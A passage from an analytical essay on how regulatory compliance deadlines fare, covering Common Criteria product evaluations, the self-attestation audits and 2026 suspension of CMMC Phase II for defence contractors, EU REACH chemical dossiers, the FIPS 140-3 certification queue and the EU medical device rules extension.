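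Oracle had a commercial interest in that outcome. Davidson told the trade magazine CRN, in *Oracle Exec Clarifies Finer Points of 'Unbreakable' Campaign*, that Oracle's evaluations gave it an edge in the federal market. Her lobbying fits the model's prediction about early compliers, but it is better evidence of what such firms want than of how common waivers were.

Nextgov's *New hopes for a security lockdown*, published weeks before the deadline, cited observers who also complained that the Defense Department had granted so many Orange Book waivers that vendors stopped taking the process seriously. A staff member of the House Armed Services Committee said a policy "waivered" to death has no credibility, and the committee had put the new requirement into a defence bill for that reason. None of them said how many waivers agencies had granted.

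The government's record may have discouraged firms from preparing, but several large companies that assemble computer systems for the government did not know about the policy when Nextgov called them. The Air Force's chief information officer said that some categories had only one evaluated product and others might have none.

Small firms had a different objection. At the March hearing, Davidson said an evaluation cost about $500,000, required the work of two staff and took nine months to a year. Robert Mines of Entercept, which sold software to protect servers from intruders, replied that many start-ups could not spare that much money or time. He added that new attacks required updates within days, so a firm could not wait for an evaluator to approve each update. Entercept was seeking certification anyway, but Mines said he knew of no study showing that evaluation made software more secure.

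### More certificates after July 2002

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Information Assurance* (2006) that the scheme's list of evaluated products had grown from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. Much of this growth came well after the July 2002 deadline. In September 2003, NIAP's laboratories had completed only 38 evaluations and had 55 under way, according to testimony in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Exploring Common Criteria* (2004).

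The deferral rules probably explain some of the delay. At the same hearing Robert Gorrie, a Defense Department official, said that a vendor could win a contract without a certificate if it agreed in the contract to have the product evaluated. He therefore expected full waivers to be very rare. This helped small firms, which could wait until they had a buyer before spending the money. It also gave vendors less reason to prepare, because one that was unsure of winning a contract did better to wait and pay for the evaluation only if it won. Oracle had paid for its evaluation in advance and risked losing the sale anyway.

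Davidson was nonetheless more optimistic at the September 2003 hearing. She said more firms were having products evaluated because industry believed the government was serious this time, but she still objected to agencies that sought waivers or tried to opt out.

Evaluation remained slow. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could start. In the 2005 fiscal year, NIAP lost about ten of the specialists who checked laboratories' work, and a replacement took one to two years to train. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 said that the products on the list were not the latest versions, and 7 said that the list lacked products they needed. Chris Klaus of Internet Security Systems said in Route Fifty's *Government, industry debate the value of Common Criteria* (2003) that a product was out of date by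 the time it was certified. Davidson disagreed and said that finding a single flaw more than paid for an evaluation.

### Did the products get safer?

NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software. These accounts suggest substantive compliance, but they come from people with a stake in the scheme.

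A vendor could exclude a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, and still sell the product with that feature included. The certificate might then be accurate even though the customer was no safer.

The policy also let vendors choose how demanding the evaluation would be. Michael Fleming of the NSA told the 2003 hearing that it set no minimum level, because officials thought any evaluation was better than none and hoped to raise the level over time. David Thompson, a laboratory director, said an EAL1 evaluation cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars. An evaluation at that level satisfied the same rule for a small fraction of what Oracle paid, which made paper compliance more tempting.

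More than three years after the deadline, the government could count the certificates issued, but nobody had measured whether the scheme worked. GAO found that NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that evaluations found or the fixes that resulted, although the laboratories had this information. Officials blamed the confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors. GAO recommended publishing summary figures, which would not have to identify any product, and the Defense Department agreed.

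The evidence from attacks is discouraging. In summer 2003, the Blaster worm infected thousands of computers through a flaw in Microsoft operating systems that had a Common Criteria certificate. O'Reilly's *Independent Security Assessments*, part of a handbook on hacking Oracle databases, describes a flaw in both Oracle's database and IBM's Informix. Both were certified, Oracle at EAL4 and Informix at EAL2, yet an overlong username could overflow the memory set aside for it, a classic way for an attacker to take control of a program. Lipner wrote that once researchers began hunting for vulnerabilities in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others.

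He gave no figures for this, and the comparison may be unfair to the evaluated products. Mines said in 2002 that attackers were concentrating on widely used software, and the big vendors that sold it could also most easily afford evaluations. So an evaluated product might have had fewer flaws than a rival and still suffered more attacks.

The scheme was not designed to find such flaws. Thompson told the 2003 hearing that an evaluation checks whether security features work as the vendor describes, and deals mainly with design and development. He said that eliminating coding errors from a complex system would take many orders of magnitude more resources. So a vendor could comply in good faith and still sell a database that fails when someone types a very long name. Part of the problem was that the standard covered too little, and a firmer deadline or a stricter waiver rule would not have fixed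 that.

Davidson partly conceded the point while defending the scheme. In GCN's *In defense of common criteria* (2007), she said that the value of assurance depends on how far a vendor embraces it. On that view, buyers learn little from a certificate if the vendor wanted only the certificate.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Lipner pointed out that most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so it was hard for a federal customer to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation. An agency could meet the 1992 deadline just by replacing its old computers. The policy may have led vendors to seek those ratings, or agencies may have complied because rated systems were already on sale. Lipner also left open whether vendors would have added the C2 features without any government scheme. Banks and other businesses that shared computers among many users had their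 own reasons to want passwords, logs and control over who could read a file.

The computer deadlines have no comparison group like the one in the coal-plant study, because every vendor faced the same federal customer at the same time. The closest substitute is to compare security classes, and that evidence is mixed. Large vendors abandoned systems at B2 and above, where no deadline applied, which suggests that a government request without a purchase requirement achieves little. But B1 had no deadline either, and evaluations at B1 grew faster than those at C2.

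Some of the growth from 20 products to 127 would have happened without the July deadline, because vendors had other reasons to get a certificate after 2002. By February 2006, 22 countries accepted one another's Common Criteria evaluations up to EAL4, so a vendor could sell a product as evaluated in all of them after a single evaluation. Ten of the agencies that GAO surveyed had also used the scheme for systems that the mandate did not cover.

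The two cases also cannot show how much the stricter exception rule achieved. The number of certified products grew more after 2002 than after 1992, as would be expected if vendors believed that agencies would no longer make exceptions. But the second policy also covered many more kinds of product. The number of exceptions under the first policy is unknown, and GAO gave no count of deferrals under the second. Other changes would also make the effect on security hard to measure. Linton Wells of the Defense Department told the House Armed Services Committee in 2002 that military networks had withstood the Code Red worm better than civilian ones. He credited this largely to the people running them and to a system, introduced by the department in 1998, for tracking whether units had fixed known vulnerabilities.

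A more basic disagreement is whether a buyer's deadline could have worked at all. Davidson argued that the federal government was the only customer big enough to change the software market by insisting on security. Lipner concluded that the federal market was too small to fundamentally change how vendors built products. Both may be right about different firms. Oracle had sold to intelligence agencies and the military for more than 20 years, so losing federal contracts would have hurt it badly. A vendor with mostly private customers could treat a certificate as a requirement for entering one more market.

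In early 2014 the US government's scheme announced that the broad evaluation of operating systems, which had been the core of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and replaced it with narrow tests of specified features. Operating systems still receive certificates under the new approach. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) is the latest in a series of revisions that began in 2015. Oracle had Oracle Linux 7 certified against an earlier version, and also at EAL1, the lowest of the seven levels.

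## What happens when firms certify their own compliance by the date?

US defence contractors had until 31 December 2017 to meet a cybersecurity standard, and for years afterwards the government mostly took their word that they had. Auditors examined 19 contractors in two reviews and found failures at all of them. The Defense Department had meanwhile begun to build a system of outside checks, but in July 2026 it suspended the main part, four months before that part was due to start.

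The 1992 and 2002 purchase deadlines covered products, which an agency could at least look up on a list, but the 2017 deadline covered the suppliers' own computer networks, which government buyers hardly ever saw.

### A deadline that nobody checked

The standard, NIST SP 800-171, contains 110 requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, or CUI. CUI is not secret, but the government must still protect it. Some technical drawings are an example. A clause in defence contracts requires any firm that keeps CUI on its own systems to meet the standard. In practice, firms attested that they met it by signing the contract.

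Government staff began assessing large contractors in July 2019, a year and a half after the deadline, according to King in *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC*. King directed the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, which does these assessments.

Many firms were not ready to certify their compliance. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* cites a trade association survey in which fewer than 60% of respondents had read the contract clause and about 45% had not read the standard. It also reports results from private assessments of contractors that knew about the clause and wanted to comply. None met every requirement. On average they had put 39% of the controls in place, while large companies had put nearly 60% in place.

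### Failures at every firm

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found failures in the security measures of all nine contractors it tested. The auditors first picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, involved no controlled unclassified information, or kept that information on government systems. They then added one contractor from an earlier audit, which made ten, but did not test one of the ten because they were looking at it only in connection with a security incident.

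| Failure | Contractors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Accounts did not lock soon enough after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| No consistent use of multifactor authentication | 7 |
| Weak passwords | 7 |
| Known vulnerabilities left open too long | 6 |
| CUI unprotected on removable media | 6 |
| Staff had more access than their jobs required | 3 |
| No proper reports or reviews of system activity | 3 |

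Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a token, as well as a password. The auditors counted seven contractors with failures in their summary, but their detailed findings show failures at all nine. Two did not use it to get into their networks, and the other seven did not use it on every workstation.

One system administrator told the auditors that the missing safeguard was a financial hardship for small businesses and promised to have it in place by June 2019. Another contractor thought its physical security made the safeguard unnecessary. A third introduced it during the audit, which suggests that the firm could have done so earlier but went without it until somebody checked.

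The Defense Department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a bidder's security before awarding a contract, and they did not always know which contracts involved controlled unclassified information (CUI). In the three-cost model, this means the chance of catching a firm that complied only on paper was close to zero.

Nine firms are too few to establish the failure rate among all 12,075. If half of all contractors had met the controls that the auditors checked, a random sample of nine would include no compliant firm only about once in 500 tries. The auditors did not choose the firms at random, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes widespread compliance hard to believe.

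Auditors reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all of them in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026). The Department of Defense's 2020 interim rule on assessing contractors' security did not apply to existing contracts, including those the auditors reviewed. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) warned that weaknesses under such contracts could remain undetected. Slides from the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA, 2022) show that by October that year, government assessors were briefing industry on the ten requirements they most often marked as unsatisfied.

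### An outside check, nine years late

In a law for the 2020 fiscal year, Congress told the Department of Defense to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which added few security duties for most firms. According to the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), CMMC was meant to verify that contractors had done what their contracts already required.

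The programme has three levels. Firms with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements every year. Firms with controlled unclassified information (CUI) must meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and those with defence-related CUI need an outside assessor to confirm that they do every three years. For the most sensitive programmes, government staff assess a further 24 requirements.

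The first version drew complaints about cost and complexity, mainly from small firms, which make up roughly three quarters of the industry. The department announced a simpler version in November 2021 but did not complete the rules until September 2025, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). It then planned to introduce the checks in stages.

| Phase | Start | What changes |
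|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Firms assess themselves as a condition of new contracts |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Many firms with CUI need a certificate from an outside assessor |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessments begin for the most sensitive work |
| IV | November 2028 | The rules reach all covered contracts |

In a January 2025 memo, the department also allowed senior acquisition officials to waive the assessment in whole or in part. A waiver applied to a solicitation, so it would excuse every firm bidding for that contract, but the firms would still have to meet the 110 requirements. The memo ruled out waivers for work that only contractors with security clearances could do. Officials told GAO that they could use waivers if outside problems, such as a shortage of assessors, interfered with the programme. GAO objected that waivers would leave those problems unsolved,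 and that frequent use could defeat the programme's purpose.

### Suspended four months early

On 13 July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, suspended Phase II and all later milestones. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) reported that the decision surprised contractors, although the complaints behind it were years old. In the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), officials said they suspended the milestones because prohibitive costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. They kept the self-assessments, promised some government-led ones, and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme.

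The suspension, unlike an extension, set no new date. Officials would not rule out cancelling the programme, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that on 3 September the department told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts. The order also reversed requests for certificates that some programme offices had begun making ahead of the date.

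#### Was it the cost?

The department estimated that a small firm's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor, assuming the firm already meets the standard. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, estimated $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside certificate and $388,600 for one that assesses itself.

On those figures, about two thirds of the cost remains after the suspension. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out that critics often confuse the cost of an assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard, which firms with CUI have had to do since 2017. A firm that had met the standard by then would pay for the assessor and for gathering evidence, but not for building a secure network. Complaints about the larger cost are therefore some of the best evidence that many firms had complied only on paper.

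The department's own consultation supports the same conclusion. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a vendor's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, says internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection. Some also complained about assessors' fees.

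New entrants have a better case, since they never promised anything in 2017 and must pay before they can bid. So do firms whose customers mark too much material as CUI. At a House hearing in November 2026, the head of a five-person company said the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, fixes and the assessment, MeriTalk reported. The co-owner of a machining firm said she could not strip the sensitive parts from an engineering drawing without removing what a subcontractor needs to do the job.

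#### Or too few assessors?

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also blamed "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026). GAO counted 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were 103 organisations by May. About 80,000 firms were expected to need a certificate, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). On a three-year cycle, that is about 27,000 assessments a year, or about 260 for each organisation.

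Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026) disputes that assessors were in short supply. The company, which sells services to contractors, said many assessors had had free capacity for months because few contractors were ready to be assessed. The two accounts can both be true, because assessors could not have served 80,000 firms at once but could still sit idle if most firms were putting off the work. One executive told Host that roughly 1% of the firms that needed a certificate had one six months before the deadline.

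With so few firms ready, the department could turn away most of its bidders, grant waivers on a large scale, or drop the date. Poireault reported that Dave Schroeder, a national security specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought unreadiness was the likely reason for the suspension. The three-cost model predicts this outcome when nearly everyone is unprepared. The assessment organisations also lost out, since each had to pass a government assessment before it could open for business. They may be slower to invest in a future scheme.

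### What the task force proposed

Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents to the consultation wanted the programme paused and reformed to some degree. She also argued that compliance is only a check at one point in time and does not amount to security.

According to Hive Systems, the task force's options include:

- consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer rules on which systems count
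- credit for work that a firm has already done under other security frameworks
- different time limits for fixing some gaps
- a move to the 2024 revision of SP 800-171
- a narrower restart of Phase II

The department had approved none of these by the end of October. The witness from the five-person company said the task force had concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of firms that bear the cost. That would help honest firms most, but the department would still have no better way to find out which of the remaining firms had done the work.

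The assessment industry wants outside checks restored. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that contractors had tried self-assessment before and that it had failed. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* was more moderate, proposing outside checks for the most damaging kinds of information and stronger self-attestation for the rest. Both organisations depend on the programme, but the audits of 2019 and 2022 support their criticism of self-assessment.

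### What contractors did next

In a survey that Redspin ran in summer 2026, 78.2% of respondents said they were continuing towards certification or already had it, and 21.9% said they had delayed it or slowed down significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). About a fifth had paused spending on certification. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents were probably more committed to the programme than the average contractor. The 78.2% also includes firms that already had a certificate and so had nothing left to delay.

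Some of the remaining pressure comes from prime contractors, the large firms that hold the main contracts and pass work to subcontractors. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors in the survey said they were relaxing the Phase II requirement for their suppliers, and 39.5% had not decided. A subcontractor may therefore still face a deadline, though its customer can change it at will.

A survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, suggests how reliable the self-assessments are. Contractors score themselves against the 110 requirements and lose points for those they don't meet. A perfect score is 110, and a weak firm can score below zero.

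| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean self-score | −12 | +33 | +51 |
| Very or extremely confident that the score is accurate | 94% | 89% | 65% |
| Feel fully prepared for an outside assessment | 4% | 1% | 1% |

The 2026 figures come from 302 contractors surveyed in May, before the suspension (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). The mean score reached a record while confidence fell sharply. Only 63% of firms reported using multifactor authentication, more than eight years after it became compulsory (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). In the previous year's survey, 69% claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 42% had submitted a score (CyberSheath, 2025).

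The fall in confidence may mean that firms inflated their scores because contracts now depended on them. It may also mean that the approach of Phase II made firms look harder at their own systems and discover how little they knew, which would be progress. The survey cannot separate these explanations. But even firms that prepare seriously tend to overestimate themselves. MeriTalk reported on another study from August 2026 in which 97% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment had hired a provider or adviser to help them prepare, but 63% said they passed at the first attempt.

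With Phase II suspended, the main threat to a dishonest contractor is a lawsuit. MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 to settle claims over their cybersecurity, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*. A firm can be liable for a false certification even if nobody breaks into its systems. The lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) argued in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the suspension may increase this risk. But a lawsuit needs somebody who knows that the firm's score is false, usually an employee, and a five-person firm has few employees.

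### Firm dates and thin dossiers in chemicals

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, combined self-certification with deadlines that the EU kept. It took effect in June 2007 on the principle of "no data, no market". A company must register a substance before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year. To register, the company gathers the safety data, judges the risks itself and sends a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency.

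Substances already on the market got later dates that depended on volume. Companies had until the end of November 2010 to register those above 1,000 tonnes a year, along with some especially hazardous ones. The deadline was 31 May 2013 for substances above 100 tonnes and 31 May 2018 for the rest.

Companies had submitted nearly 25,000 registration dossiers to the agency by the first date, and they submitted about 9,000 more for the second and about 33,000 for the third. By then some 13,600 companies had registered about 21,500 substances. These counts do not give a rate of on-time compliance, because a company could lawfully avoid registering a substance by no longer selling it, reducing its volume below one tonne or buying it from a supplier that had registered it.

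Firms could easily comply on paper at registration. The agency checked that the dossier was complete, but the law did not let it judge the quality of the data at that stage. Detailed checks came later, and the law required them for only 5% of dossiers in each volume band.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and Environment Agency screened dossiers for substances above 1,000 tonnes. In their 2018 results, about a third fell short of the information requirements, and the screening could not determine whether many of the others met them. The EU agency's detailed checks that year found important gaps in about 70% of the dossiers it examined. But it had picked dossiers that looked doubtful, so the German figure is a better guide to large-volume substances in general.

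A company could have submitted a deficient dossier in good faith. The law tells companies to test on animals only as a last resort, and they often left out an animal test and argued that data on a similar substance was enough. Authorities frequently found this argument too weak. Even a poor dossier usually contained some data, which the agency published.

In 2020 the EU responded by raising the minimum share of dossiers that the agency must examine from 5% to 20%. This was two years after the last deadline, and by then a company with a thin dossier could have been selling its product for a decade.

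### When policy and practice separate

Sociologists call the gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who set out the idea in 1977, argued that organisations adopt policies and procedures partly because outsiders expect them to, even where these get in the way of the work. An organisation can satisfy the outsiders and still work efficiently if it leaves its daily routines unchanged. This works only if nobody looks closely, so inspections become rare or ceremonial, and each side relies on the other's good faith.

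The defence case fits the idea of decoupling well in one respect. Contracting offices accepted a signature without checking compliance, and a check might have lost the firm its contract and the office its supplier. But the administrator who told auditors that multifactor authentication cost too much was hardly pretending to comply. The firms that had never read the standard were not decoupling either, because they had no policy to depart from.

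In 1997, James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell compared early and later adopters of total quality management, a method of improving work processes, among more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters tended to adapt it to their own problems and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard version, which gained them legitimacy but improved their efficiency less.

For deadlines, this suggests that firms that comply at the last moment will do so less thoroughly. REACH isn't a fair test of this, because its later dates were for smaller volumes, which needed less data. Lateness cannot explain the German result, since those dossiers were for the substances with the earliest date. The hospitals also chose whether and when to adopt, while contractors and chemical companies were legally required to comply.

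Research on ISO 14001 is a better guide to what Phase II might have achieved. Under this voluntary standard, outside auditors certify how firms manage their environmental impact. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified US facilities spent less time in breach of air pollution law than similar uncertified ones. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found in 2011 that the benefit depended on how thoroughly a facility had implemented the standard, which could not be judged from the certificate. Olivier Boiral studied certified organisations in Canada and described much of the system as a ceremony for the auditors.

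An outside certificate therefore seems to narrow the gap but not close it. CMMC assessors would have interviewed staff and tested selected measures as well as read documents, which should make a purely ceremonial system harder to sustain. But they would normally have returned only every three years, and the firm would have vouched for itself in between.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organisation can also carry out a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. Davies made a complaint of this kind in September 2026, saying that CMMC did not deal with how to make a manufacturing line resilient to attack. Outside assessors would have caught the missing tokens that auditors found in 2019, but they would not have made a factory's machines safer from hackers if the 110 requirements did not cover those machines.

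## What happens when the date comes before the evaluators are ready?

Outside checks can narrow the gap between a firm's certificate and its practice only if there are enough evaluators. If the date arrives while evaluators still have a long queue, the regulator has to keep the date, move it or accept unfinished evaluations. The US and Canadian programme that certifies encryption kept its September 2026 date after using lighter reviews to shorten its queue. The European Union postponed its date for medical devices by more than three years, but only for manufacturers that had joined the queue.

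### How the queue forms

Suppose 60 developers, including Larkfield, need an audit, and the country's auditors can complete 30 a year between them. The law gives two years' notice. If firms apply at a steady rate, the auditors have just enough time to audit them all.

Now suppose that 12 firms apply in the first 18 months and the other 48 in the last six. The auditors complete the 12 early audits and 15 of the later ones, so 33 firms have no certificate at the deadline. The last firm gets its certificate about 13 months late. The auditors had time for 45 audits in the first 18 months, but they can't recover the time they didn't use.

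A queue also makes it safer for the firm to delay applying. Larkfield can truthfully say that it has applied and that the auditors are behind, and the regulator can't easily tell whether it applied late on purpose. If the regulator keeps the date, firms have a reason to apply early because the last to apply lose the most, but an extension removes that penalty.

Evaluators also have to guess whether customers will come, because they will hire and train staff only if they expect demand. CMMC assessors who had hired and trained staff lost much of their market when the Defense Department suspended Phase II. But if training takes a year or more, evaluators who wait for the rush before hiring will be too late. Sometimes evaluators cannot start at all because the technical standard is unfinished, as happened with the EU's AI law.

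A badly prepared application takes longer to audit because the evaluator has to send it back with questions. The length of a queue therefore depends on how well firms prepare as well as on how many evaluators there are. The arithmetic leaves this out because it is based on every audit taking the same time.

### Encryption: a date that held

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and handles the keys. When US agencies encrypt sensitive information outside national security systems, they must use modules certified against a federal standard, FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and then staff of a joint programme run by NIST and the Canadian government review its report. A full certificate normally lasts five years.

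In 2019 a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, replaced FIPS 140-2. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the new version made few major technical changes but many procedural ones. The programme accepted new submissions from September 2020 and closed the old standard to most new modules a year later. Vendors that had signed a laboratory contract before 15 June 2021 could ask for an extension until 1 April 2022. All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates would move to a "historical" list after 21 September 2026.

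Vendors had seven years' notice, but the FIPS 140-3 validation programme had very few reviewers. By early 2024, more than three years after submissions opened, it had validated only 19 modules, according to the consultancy Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. Lawlor (2025) estimated in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a testing laboratory's slides, that about 15 people were serving 23 laboratories. Testing a module at the lowest security level took two to four months, but certification took about a year because of the queue. The programme issued seven validations in August and September 2025, with 236 modules still under review. It told laboratories to expect the queue to clear by the middle of 2026.

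That forecast was wrong. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, counted 285 modules in active review, 234 in laboratory testing and 614 with full certification. Because certification took about a year, almost none of the modules still in the laboratory could be ready by September.

#### Lighter reviews

The programme had already tried to shorten the queue by accepting less complete reviews. Under the interim validation it announced in 2024, a module could get a two-year certificate if an accredited laboratory had fully tested it and recommended it. SafeLogic's *NIST Announces Availability of FIPS 140-3 Interim Validation Option* explains that the laboratory also had to sign a checklist of the requirements. Government staff then checked the submission for completeness. The certificate was labelled interim, and NIST would move it to the historical list if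 the vendor did not file a follow-up submission within the two years.

The laboratory atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation* described these certificates as having "reduced assurance", because the reviews were less rigorous. Buyers could at least tell from the label which certificates had received a lighter review. But the same reviewers would have to handle the follow-up submissions, many of which would arrive in 2026, when the old certificates were also about to lapse. Lawlor wrote that interim validation had not significantly shortened timelines. The programme next planned narrower reviews for some kinds of module, such as software at the lowest security level.

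#### No waivers, but some discretion

Agencies could not ask for a waiver, because the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 contains no power to grant one. The statute it replaced, as reprinted by Justia, let the Secretary of Commerce waive a standard that would harm an agency's mission or cause a large financial loss not offset by savings elsewhere in government. The Secretary could delegate this power to agency heads, but had to notify Congress and publish each waiver. NIST's *Compliance FAQs* warns that some standards still describe a waiver process that is no longer valid.

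The historical list gives agencies some of that discretion back. Under NIST's guidance, they should not buy a historical module for a new system, but they may decide for themselves whether the risk of continuing to use one is acceptable. This grandfathers existing systems with no end date, and the guidance does not mention notifying Congress. Repealing formal waivers may therefore have left the public knowing less about the exceptions agencies make.

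Cloud providers whose replacement module was still in the queue had three options under FedRAMP's guidance:

- They could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate.
- They could stay on the historical module and record it as an open vulnerability.
- They could move early to the new module, before its certification was complete, and record that as an open vulnerability.

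FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not" help providers choose. Moving early to the newer module might be technically safer, since it probably has more recent fixes. But it is awkward for compliance, because NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected.

#### After September 2026

The programme kept to its date. Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, reported the change on the day, and Knox Systems' *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* says the old certificates are now good only for existing systems. The queue remained but shrank in August, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, which copies the official review list every day. NIST's *Modules In Process List* was a little shorter again by the end of November, while the number of modules in laboratories, given in NIST's *IUT List*, had barely changed since July.

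| Date | In laboratory testing | In government review | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 243 | 236 | Lawlor |
| July 2026 | 234 | 285 | FedRAMP |
| 3 August 2026 | – | 226 | sec-certs |
| 10 September 2026 | – | 198 | sec-certs |
| Late November 2026 | 226 | 181 | NIST |

FedRAMP may have counted differently, so the drop between July and August could be smaller than it looks. Some entries are new versions of products that have already been through the process, such as Apple's modules for its 2027 operating systems, which entered laboratory testing in October 2026. New versions keep arriving, so the list would never be empty, even if every vendor were on time.

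The November review list gives the status of 172 modules. Laboratories still had to deal with reviewers' comments on 52 of them, and another 13 were waiting for a resubmission. So more than a third of the queue was waiting for laboratories or vendors rather than for the government. Microsoft's modules for Windows 11 had been on the laboratory list since April 2025. NIST calls that list a marketing service for vendors, and NIST does not know when a laboratory will submit its report. A vendor can therefore advertise that its product is being tested long before the government has seen it.

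The programme seems to have sped up. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 certificate records for the new standard in December; FedRAMP had counted 614 in July. If the two counts are comparable, the programme issued about 240 certificates in five months, far faster than a year earlier. The counts do not show how much of the increase came from extra work and how much from narrower reviews, or whether the narrower reviews missed anything.

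Queues can also delay real improvements in security, because firms that want to adopt them have to wait for certification. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a free encryption library used in many products, released algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Its certificate came about 19 months later. Only 23 of Hurst's 854 records covered either of the main new algorithms. He wrote that customers who must move to them can be "stuck with a deadline and no way to meet it".

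FedRAMP has relaxed its own rules for a related reason. Its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) accepts the "update stream" of a validated module, so a provider can install newer versions without waiting for each to be certified. This doesn't cover new algorithms, because nobody has validated them.

#### Why vendors had reason to believe the date

This programme had kept to awkward deadlines before. NIST's *Archived Notices* record two that fell at the end of 2017. One concerned key wrapping, the encryption of one key with another. NIST enforced it by moving modules that still used older methods to the historical list and refusing to extend certificates.

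The other concerned key establishment, the way two computers agree on a shared key. The standard left out methods already widely used in products, so NIST delayed enforcement until it had revised the standard. It published the revision in April 2018. On 1 July 2022 the programme moved many modules that did not meet the revised standard to the historical list, according to FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022).

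NIST therefore delayed a date when its own standard was unfinished, but not when vendors were unready. This earned it a much better reputation than the Defense Department got from its Orange Book waivers. The 2026 queue still formed, because a credible date gives vendors a reason to apply but doesn't increase the number of reviewers. Keeping the date was also easier for NIST because a historical certificate stops new purchases but doesn't require agencies to switch off working systems.

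### Medical devices: a date that moved

Keeping the date would have done far more harm in the EU's reform of its medical device rules. In 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. The EU responded with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which required better clinical evidence from manufacturers and stricter supervision of notified bodies.

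The EU postponed the regulation's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old law could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. After that, nearly every device that needed an outside certificate would need a new one. The notified bodies had to requalify before they could issue new certificates, and the first did so only in January 2019. By late 2022, 36 had qualified.

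The European Commission set out the problem when it proposed an extension in January 2023.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid certificates under the old law when counted in 2022 | 22,793 |
| Of these, expiring in the first five months of 2024 | 17,095 |
| Applications under the new law by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| Certificates issued under the new law by October 2022 | 1,990 |

At that pace, the Commission expected about 7,000 new certificates by May 2024. Certification commonly took 13 to 18 months, so a manufacturer that had not applied by the end of 2022 was already likely to miss the date. The Commission said that notified bodies had too little capacity and that many manufacturers had not prepared. If the deadline had held, hospitals would have lost devices for which they had no substitute.

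The EU adopted the extension in March 2023. The riskiest devices and most implants now had until 31 December 2027 to obtain a new certificate, and lower-risk ones such as hearing aids had until 31 December 2028. But a manufacturer got the extra time only if it did the following:

- It had to file an application and have a quality system that met the new law by 26 May 2024.
- It had to sign a contract with a notified body by 26 September 2024.
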